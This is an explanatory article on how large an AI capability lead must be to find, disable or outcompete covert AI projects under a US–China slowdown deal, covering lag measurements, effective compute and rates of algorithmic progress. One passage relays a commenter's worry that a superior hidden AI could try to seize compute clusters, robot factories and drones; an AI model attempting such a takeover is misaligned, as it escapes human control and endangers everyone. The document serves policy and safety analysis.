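# How large an AI capability lead must be to neutralize covert rival projects

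## When a lead makes a hidden AI project harmless

An AI capability lead is how far the most capable AI project is ahead of a rival. It matters for arms control because a government that agrees to limit AI has to consider that others may cheat. A cheater that starts close behind may reach a dangerous capability before anyone notices, while inspectors may have time to catch one that starts far enough behind, or its work may never become a threat. Researchers' estimates of how large the lead must be range from weeks to years.

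Suppose that the United States and China agree to limit how capable AI may become. Only a few companies can design or manufacture the chips that advanced AI needs, so the two governments tell those companies to sell only to licensed customers, and use customer records to trace chips already sold. Each country then moves its chips into licensed data centres, where the other's auditors can see what the chips are doing. But one government, and it could be either, under-reports its chips and keeps a small share in an unlisted building, where it goes on training a military AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes roughly this danger.

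The projects in the licensed data centres are sanctioned projects, meaning that a government or an international agreement permits them. In the usual form of the problem, they have the most capable AI. The project in the unlisted building is a hidden (or covert) project, which its owners conceal from the authorities that would forbid or stop it.

The case comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Its six authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together, which delays superintelligence (AI vastly better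 than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the central demand as a "verified slowdown". In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explained the plan's principles: buying time, making AI research transparent, spreading the technology widely, and keeping the arrangement reversible, so that the data centres built under the deal are destroyed if it collapses. The authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent. They also modelled how a hidden project would fare under the deal, in more detail than anyone else has in public.

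### What a hidden project runs on

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to carry out arithmetic, and AI developers use it to train models and to run them. During training, chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well. Running a copy of the finished model takes far less compute. In *AI 2027*, the same team's earlier scenario, a fictional company that has finished training a model has enough compute free to run 200,000 copies, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. A hidden project that completes one large training run therefore gains a workforce of AI copies almost at once.

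Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A thousand H100s that achieve 40 percent of that rate in practice would perform 10^24 operations in about a month.

That total is also a threshold in a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations and monitor any run above 10^22. Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. They think inspectors could enforce the limits because AI chips are expensive and specialised,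 and frontier work takes thousands of them. Still, a thousand chips are much easier to conceal than one of today's giant data centres, so a limit this low also forbids runs that a determined cheat could plausibly hide.

Covert AI projects become easier to hide as algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for a given capability. An AI that takes a data centre the size of a city today might later take only the hardware of a university department. At that point, Astral Codex Ten warns, agreements between parties that do not trust each other stop working, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as limit training. Plan A leaves the research public but tries to slow it, so that most of the sanctioned projects' progress comes from additional chips. In the discussion beneath the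 AI Futures Project's announcement, a reply on the plan's behalf explains that progress from chips is easier to reverse, because the two sides can destroy each other's chips if the deal fails. They cannot destroy a published method, which a hidden project can also read.

The last basic term is the capability ceiling, the highest AI capability that an agreement allows sanctioned projects to build. Under Plan A, both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate from the early 2030s, then in the mid-2030s hold it at about the level of the best human experts. A hidden project is not bound by the ceiling, so the lead shrinks whenever the ceiling is held in place and the hidden project keeps advancing.

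### Finding, disabling and outcompeting

To neutralize a hidden project is to find, disable or outcompete it before it can do serious harm or grows impossible to stop.

To find a hidden project, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, power monitoring, inspections of suspect sites, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. In the case above, an auditor might notice that a manufacturer shipped more chips than the licensed data centres contain, and then use one province's electricity records to locate the building.

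Disabling the project means stopping it, whether by seizing the chips, sabotaging the software, cutting the power or bombing the site. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion imagines a world where the great powers have already dismantled their own chip industry out of fear of AI. In that world, the commenter gives espionage a better than 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project and thinks bombing would very likely follow. The percentage is a personal guess with no model behind it, but most enforcement proposals rely on the same sequence of discovery followed by force.

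Outcompeting a hidden project leaves it running but makes it matter less. According to a reply defending Plan A in the same discussion, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in a world where sanctioned projects had already spread very capable AI everywhere. If the world had instead shut down AI development for decades, the same project might, after enough algorithmic progress, be close to building the only superintelligence on Earth.

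### Why less than world domination may be enough

Writing on AI races often sets a higher bar than this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

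A country can be much stronger than its opponent and still fall well short of Bostrom's standard. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was by every measure more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to secure the government it wanted in any of the three countries. The essay's extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have met every attempt at contact with violence. No industrial nation has found a morally acceptable way to impose its will on them.

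These are failures to govern people, but stopping a hidden AI project is a narrower task. The leader only needs to shut down one collection of chips, not choose the rival's government or win over its population. American forces could destroy a building in Kabul, once they knew which one, long before anyone could say who would rule the city. So the lead needed to stop a single hidden project may be considerably smaller than the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage. How much smaller depends on who owns the project. A nuclear-armed state may treat a strike on its data centre as an act of war, and then even a very large lead may not make the strike worth ordering. Finding the project is also a major requirement, and military strength alone is not enough to meet it.

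A hidden project can become dangerous well before it could dominate anybody. The worst case in Astral Codex Ten is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors and progress accelerates until the project's owner holds a decisive strategic advantage. But Mateusz observes that an AI might be able to destabilize civilization, or take it over, without being able to reliably shift the world order in its builder's favour. The capability level that matters for enforcement is therefore the danger point, at which a hidden project could do serious harm or nobody could stop it, whichever comes first.

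### The lead, the remaining distance and the speed

The risk from a hidden project depends directly on how far the rival is from the danger point and how fast it is closing that gap. A statement such as "China is six months behind" describes only how far the rival is behind the leader.

Scher and colleagues (2025) distinguish a developer's lead over its rivals from the time left until superintelligence. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. Both figures measure a lead, and the researchers add that it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. A leader that passed the danger point long ago could be five years ahead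 of a rival that is one month short of it, or a leader could be one month ahead while both have a decade to go.

Speed varies just as independently, and Kokotajlo's argument for reversibility, in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, depends on it. If companies stop on the brink of AI that improves itself and the deal later collapses, they resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times the compute and cover the remaining distance much faster. A hidden project, by contrast, has only the chips it diverted and whatever it can smuggle in later, and chips wear out. It would also struggle to use the sanctioned projects' AI for its own research, according to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, because the deal's inspectors monitor how people use those systems. A rival's speed also depends partly on the leader's, since in Kokotajlo's view Chinese progress largely piggybacks on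 American progress and would slow if American progress did.

At a steady speed, the remaining distance and the speed combine by simple division:

time to the danger point = remaining distance ÷ speed

Suppose the remaining distance would take two years to cover at the pace leading companies kept before the agreement (the numbers are invented). A hidden project would need ten years at a fifth of that pace, or one year at double the pace. In practice, the project will speed up as AI helps with the research, and the last stretch may be the fastest.

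### A test of time

Authorities neutralize a hidden project by finding and stopping it if

time to find it + time to stop it < time to the danger point

with the clock starting on the day the project begins its secret work. If they need three years to find the project in the example and one more to stop it, they beat the slow version by six years and miss the fast version by three. The leader's lead can be identical in both.

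The time to find a covert project ends when the authorities know where it is and have evidence they are willing to act on. A suspicious electricity bill is not enough. The time to stop the project then includes the argument over whether the evidence is good enough, any ultimatum and negotiation, the action itself, and getting some assurance that the work will not resume elsewhere. That assurance may be hard to get because a trained model's weights are a computer file, and a copy can survive even if the building is destroyed.

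Nobody knows any of the three times in advance, so whether a real project passes the test is a matter of probability. The times are also correlated. A project with more chips becomes dangerous sooner, but it is also found sooner because it uses more power, needs more staff and leaves more chips unaccounted for in sales records. A smaller project is harder to find but takes longer to become dangerous. Because the cheat chooses the size, an enforcement scheme works only if it can handle the size that suits the cheat best.

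The lead affects the inequality only by changing its terms. A more capable AI might help analysts sift intelligence or help engineers disable a data centre without bombing it, and a rival that starts further behind usually has further to go. But the leader's discoveries help the rival if they leak or are published under an agreement.

Outcompeting a hidden project instead raises the danger point, because how dangerous a capability is depends on what everyone else has. An AI that can break into most hospital networks is a serious threat when human staff have to fix the vulnerabilities, but a lesser one when a better AI has already fixed them. If the rest of the world's defences improve at least as fast as the hidden project, the project may never reach the danger point, even if no inspector finds it.

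People disagree about whether a richer and more automated world is harder to threaten. In the AI Futures Project discussion, the commenter who expected bombing argues that Plan A makes hidden projects more dangerous, because an AI smarter than everyone else's could try to take over the huge computing clusters, robot factories and drones that the plan's growth has produced. Without these, it would have to build them first, in view of everyone. The capability ceiling is also a problem, because sanctioned projects that have reached it stop building better AI. They can keep strengthening the world's defences with the AI they have, but a hidden project that keeps improving will eventually have the more capable AI.

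## Leads measured in months

Governments and AI companies usually state a lead in months. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI czar, put the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead during a longer delay. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

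Measuring a lead in months is useful for enforcement because inspectors can compare it with the time they need to find and stop a hidden project. But a measured lag only shows how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's current level, and the lag doesn't measure how far away the danger point is.

### From two scores to a lag

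To compute a lag, a researcher picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, or an index that combines several benchmarks. The researcher then finds the date on which the leader first reached some score and the date on which the follower matched it, and subtracts:

lag = date the follower matched the score − date the leader first reached it

A common index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

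The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6, which puts it between GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5. The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight counting from GPT-5. A straight line between those two models crosses 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of about seven months.

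Companies release models only every few weeks or months, and two models rarely get the same score, so there is often no exact match from which to measure a lag. Using the leader's next higher-scoring model understates the lag, and using its next lower-scoring one overstates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 therefore prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides' scores and compare those.

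Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the world's best model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. The lag averaged four months, or six when the open-weight model's central score had to be strictly higher.

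The gap on a given day averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore a generous estimate of how close the followers are, because the 5 percent rule resolves doubtful cases in their favor.

The gap in points and the lag in months can also change independently. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead of it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points, but Kimi's lag in months behind Gemini 3 Pro stayed the same.

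### The gaps in 2026

Four months is slightly more than the three-month average gap that Epoch AI found between open-weight models and closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access, from January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, whether open-weight or closed, have lagged behind American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of the index in that time was American. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two averages differ partly because they cover different periods.

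Other estimates of the Chinese lag are close to this. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) reported that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies' use of American models for training. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast that China would be three to six months behind through 2028, based on the two countries' access to chips. It put the American share of the world's advanced AI chips at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, but assumed that China would gather most of its share into one national project while American chips stayed scattered among rival companies.

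Government testers have tried to measure the lag independently of what developers report. In the United States this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

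A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the full table of results, so an easy question that every model answers correctly adds little information about which model is ahead.

In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing any results, and two were not public, so DeepSeek could not have tuned the model to those two. *How far behind are open models* similarly finds, using different tests, that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies hosting an open model may run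 a degraded version, which would make the gap look larger than it is. This is less of a concern for CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own cloud servers and reproduced one of the company's published scores.

Cyber capability is closer to what an enforcement agency would fear. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. The upper estimate of seven months comes from these networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has only a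 few of them.

The most cyber-capable open-weight model in that study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers its overall capability, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, places it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score. The same model has a different lag on each test:

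| Test of GLM-5.2 | Earlier model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

The longest lag is about twice the shortest, so an official who hears that a rival is "four months behind" should ask which test produced the figure. Another test could easily add three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model six to seven months behind on cyber. That later result is poor evidence that the gap has widened since AISI's study, because Epoch AI used a different index.

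### How much a month is worth

A month contains more progress at some times than at others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the task horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, a lead in time converts to a lead in capability as follows:

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

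If AI time horizons double every 207 days, close to the seven-month pace that METR found for 2019 to 2025, a developer with a six-month lead has a horizon 1.8 times as long as its follower's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would make the horizon 4.1 times as long. If the follower's AI can handle two-hour tasks, the leader's can handle tasks of just under four hours at the slower pace and over eight hours at the faster one.

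So a rival that stays exactly six months behind may be falling further behind in what its AI can do. If safety depends on the leader's AI having four times the rival's horizon, the leader needs a lead of six months at the faster pace and nearly 14 months at the slower one.

Epoch AI's ECI scores rise much more steadily, by about 0.8 points a month from GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and by about 1.1 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Index points and task hours are different scales, and there is no rule for converting either into danger. METR has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the task horizon cannot show how much a month of progress is worth beyond that length.

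A follower may also fail to repeat a sudden jump on schedule. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest rises in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautioned that its four-to-seven-month estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, provided an early test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the American models ran code of their choosing on the target about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. The assessment used few benchmarks, and three months is shorter than the usual lag, so Kimi K3's successors may still catch up on schedule.

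Measuring a lead in months can be misleading under a capability ceiling. Suppose sanctioned projects reach the ceiling in January 2035 and stay there, and a hidden project reaches the same level in January 2038. The hidden project has then caught up and could be ahead by February, even though subtracting the dates would put it three years behind.

### How followers catch up

Today's lags are short partly because followers learn from the leader, sometimes without any secret information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other developers produced their own within months. Some used several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Once one company has shown that something works, others know the effort is likely to succeed and commit people and chips to it.

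Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Despite limited public information, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. This is only one case, but it suggests that keeping a method unpublished may not protect a lead for years.

AI companies also learn each other's methods. The AI Futures Project describes some luring away a competitor's top researchers with higher salaries and debriefing them for technical secrets, while others learn from published papers or by talking to a rival's model. The team thinks this leakage is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Governments could tighten security, but researchers confined to a military base without phones might quit, which would slow the leader as well.

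In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Distillation requires only a modest amount of text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

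The gains from distillation shrink when the student model is small. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. A developer would probably still need to train its model by trial and error for it to reason well across many kinds of tasks. The leader can also block distillation by keeping its best model to itself.

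Theft could be the fastest way for a follower to catch up, because copying a finished model's weights gives it that model immediately, without a training run. In *AI 2027*, China steals both algorithmic secrets and weights but never fully closes the gap, because it has fewer chips and the American projects keep advancing.

Copying by any other route takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would advance. In practice, the follower also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could copy their rivals' findings.

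ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers. This undercuts Amodei's assumption that each month of slowdown shortens the lead by a month. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the lead might barely change. The calculation is hypothetical, but it fits the evidence that followers rely heavily on the leader.

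A hidden project would have only some of these advantages. It could read whatever the sanctioned projects publish and try to steal their weights. But poaching well-known researchers would attract attention, and so might collecting billions of tokens from models whose use inspectors monitor. Without those sources of help, a hidden project could fall behind faster than Chinese companies do today. Distillation and imitation mainly help a developer catch up, so they would help less as the project drew level, and once it passed the capability ceiling it would have no stronger model to copy. Published research could still make its chips more productive, but it would have to make any other advances itself.

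### What a public score leaves out

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial advantage, and Epoch AI warns that this may make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

The error is more dangerous with a hidden project, because it can overstate the lead rather than understate it. A government might publish models that trail the frontier by eight months while its secret laboratory trails by only two. The public lag would then reassure people who ought to be worried. Intelligence agencies could look for indirect signs, such as missing chips or researchers who have stopped publishing, but they could not convert these into a benchmark score. Even inspectors who found the laboratory would need access to the model to measure its capability.

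Matching the leader's score on a test is also easier than matching its general ability. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent on a set of school competition mathematics problems, slightly above Claude Mythos Preview. That test had become too easy to separate the two models. On an unpublished test that required rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. AI research is harder to test than mathematics or programming because it includes choosing which experiments to run and working out why one failed. A follower could match the leader on every published benchmark and still be much worse at building the next model.

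A score also doesn't include how many copies of a model its owner can run. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to one. If both countries had the same model and devoted the same share of their chips to running it, the United States would have 16 AI researchers for every Chinese one. The American researchers would also have more chips for experiments, which matters because the AI Futures Project expects experiments to become the bottleneck. In its model of near-superintelligent AI, a research workforce 1,000 times larger speeds up progress by only 25 times.

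A model that is cheaper to run can offset part of this disadvantage. For tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek at the developers' advertised prices. AISI did not run DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek, so the real costs may differ. Advertised prices also include profit margins and discounts, so the difference in computing power may be much smaller. But even if a hidden project's model cut the chips needed per copy only tenfold, the project could run as many AI researchers as the leader on a cluster one-tenth the size.

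## Leads measured in effective compute

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A project with 500 chips has as much effective compute as one with 1,000 if its algorithms need only half as many operations to produce an equally capable model. A lead in effective compute is a ratio, such as ten to one. Outsiders may be able to estimate a project's physical computing power by counting its chips, even if it releases no models, but its algorithms are harder to observe.

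Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains efficiency with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method moves the curve to the left, so a developer reaches the same capability with less compute. If the developer needs only a third as much, efficiency has tripled, and each chip achieves as much as three did before. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, but the gains they measure also include better training data.

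### What compute buys

A project can divide its chips among training, experiments and running copies of finished models, so its lead in total chips can differ from its lead in training compute. Suppose a sanctioned project has 200 times as many chips as a hidden one, but uses most of them to serve customers and only a tenth to train its best model. If the hidden project trains on half of its chips, the sanctioned project has only 40 times as many chips in training. The hidden project could narrow the gap in training compute further by training for longer.

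National totals can also mislead, because a country's chips may be split among several companies. Google, probably the best-supplied American company, had only about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to the AI Futures Project, while OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China pooled its chips as the team forecast, its national project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, and a leading American project with 15 to 20 percent would have at most twice as much. A hidden project should likewise be compared with the largest sanctioned project, unless the sanctioned projects pool their chips.

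### From a ratio to a lag

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so the conversion from a ratio to a time uses logarithms:

years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Suppose the leader has 200 times as much effective compute as its rival, and effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. The rival is about two years behind (ln(200) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 1.96), meaning the leader had the rival's present effective compute about two years ago.

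The assumed growth rate of 15 would result from a fivefold yearly increase in physical compute and a threefold yearly increase in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Replacing the fivefold increase with that figure gives a lag of 2.1 years, so the lag is not very sensitive to the exact growth rate.

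A hidden project would probably grow more slowly than the frontier, because buying more chips could expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that a project's hardware is fixed at 1/200 of the leader's current hardware, and that it starts with equally good algorithms and improves only by adopting better ones. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the project reaches the leader's present effective compute after ln(200) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.8 years.

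Both results start from the same gap. If the leader keeps growing 15-fold a year while the hidden project grows threefold, the lag increases from two years to 4.8 by the time the hidden project reaches the leader's old level. But if the leader has stopped at a capability ceiling, the hidden project has caught up by then.

The danger point may also be higher or lower than the leader's present level. If it requires ten times the leader's effective compute, the hidden project must increase its own effective compute 2,000-fold, which takes 6.9 years at the same rate of threefold growth a year. If it requires a tenth of the leader's effective compute, the project needs a 20-fold increase, which takes 2.7 years.

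### How fast algorithms improve

The time a hidden project needs depends heavily on how quickly efficiency improves, and researchers' estimates of this differ widely.

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation of this form:

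error = A ÷ (effective model size)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

The equation lets each unit of model size and data become more productive every year, at a rate estimated by the fit. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months. Across that interval alone, the hidden project's disadvantage of having one two-hundredth of the leader's hardware is equivalent to between 3.2 and 8.9 years of algorithmic progress.

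Their estimate covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out everything developers do afterwards, such as training the model to reason through problems, which has become a major source of improvement.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate algorithms from compute, they assumed that

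capability = k × ln(training compute) + algorithmic quality

The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer trained at several sizes. Any capability a newer model has beyond what its compute predicts counts as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI reports a main result of sixfold a year, with a range of twofold to 50-fold across model families.

The range is so wide largely because k is hard to estimate. Suppose two models used the same training compute, and the newer one's extra capability is equivalent to using six times as much compute. If the true k is half the estimated value, the same extra capability is equivalent to using 36 times as much. The estimate of k came from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

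The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the paper identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year in the median result and about 60-fold in a weighted average.

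This method is easy to understand but sensitive to individual models. The fastest line implies a 30,000-fold improvement a year. It starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. But removing Grok 3 still leaves a steep line, and most of the other data filters MIRI tried gave between tenfold and 100-fold improvement a year.

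A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a fast rate of improvement in training efficiency. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model took more compute to run because it used many more tokens in its answers. A hidden project that copied this approach would need less compute for training but could run fewer copies of its model.

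One critic commenting on the post objected to combining results that differ so widely, and pointed out that newer models may have been tuned to the benchmarks. But the critic agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. The critic forecast that the compute needed for a given score would fall about 13-fold over the next year, while MIRI forecast 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of two to 200. Epoch AI's best guess for overall progress is tenfold, with an 80 percent range of two to 50.

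The table applies these rates to the project with fixed hardware 200 times smaller than the leader's.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Years to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 3.0 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.3 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.3 |

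Inspectors who need three years to find and stop the project would have ample time at the slowest of these rates but too little at the three fastest. Plan A predicts slower progress than this arithmetic gives, partly because its proposed deal would slow the algorithmic research that a hidden project could use.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The estimates differ partly because they measure two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to repeat an existing capability. Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms would improve the most capable models if compute stayed the same. MIRI measured catch-up progress, while the two teams led by Ho tried to isolate improvements in the algorithms.

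Catch-up progress is probably faster because a follower can imitate the leader and train on its outputs, though this stops helping once the follower has caught up. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute.

A hidden project may progress faster while it is catching up to the leader, when it has a stronger model to copy, than after it draws level. Suppose its effective compute grows 16-fold a year until it reaches the leader's present level, and threefold a year after that. If catching up takes 1.9 years and the danger point is ten times the leader's present effective compute, the project needs another 2.1 years to reach it, or 4.0 years in total. Applying the catch-up rate throughout would give 2.7 years.

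The catch-up rate may be too fast even for the first stage, because it describes companies that can learn from one another more freely than a hidden project could. But a project that stole the leader's weights would skip the first stage, so security at the sanctioned projects could affect the result more than whether progress is threefold or sixfold.

### Cheaper for everyone

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why greater compute efficiency can help a small project without closing its gap with the leader. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000. By 2021, better algorithms and cheaper chips had helped cut the cost to $5.

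The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so a large investor moves ahead at the same time. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large company is the first to develop a dangerous capability. By the time a smaller company develops it, the large company has discovered an even more dangerous one.

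The access effect makes covert projects easier to hide over time. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today and efficiency triples every year, it will take about 400 chips in five years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, it will take about 13. A treaty limit on the size of training runs therefore has to keep falling to provide the same protection.

The performance effect gives governments some warning. If sanctioned projects discover dangerous capabilities first, governments can test for them and prepare defences before a smaller, hidden project catches up. The warning lasts until the hidden project makes up the difference, which takes 1.3 to 4.8 years in the table. The warning is useful only if the sanctioned project recognises the danger and tells the government.

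A capability ceiling removes much of this advantage. Pilz and colleagues describe tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, where the best systems are already so accurate that further improvement has little value. On such tasks, leaders gain little from better algorithms while followers continue to catch up. Sanctioned projects held at a ceiling would be in the same position, although they could still use efficiency gains to run more copies of their existing AI.

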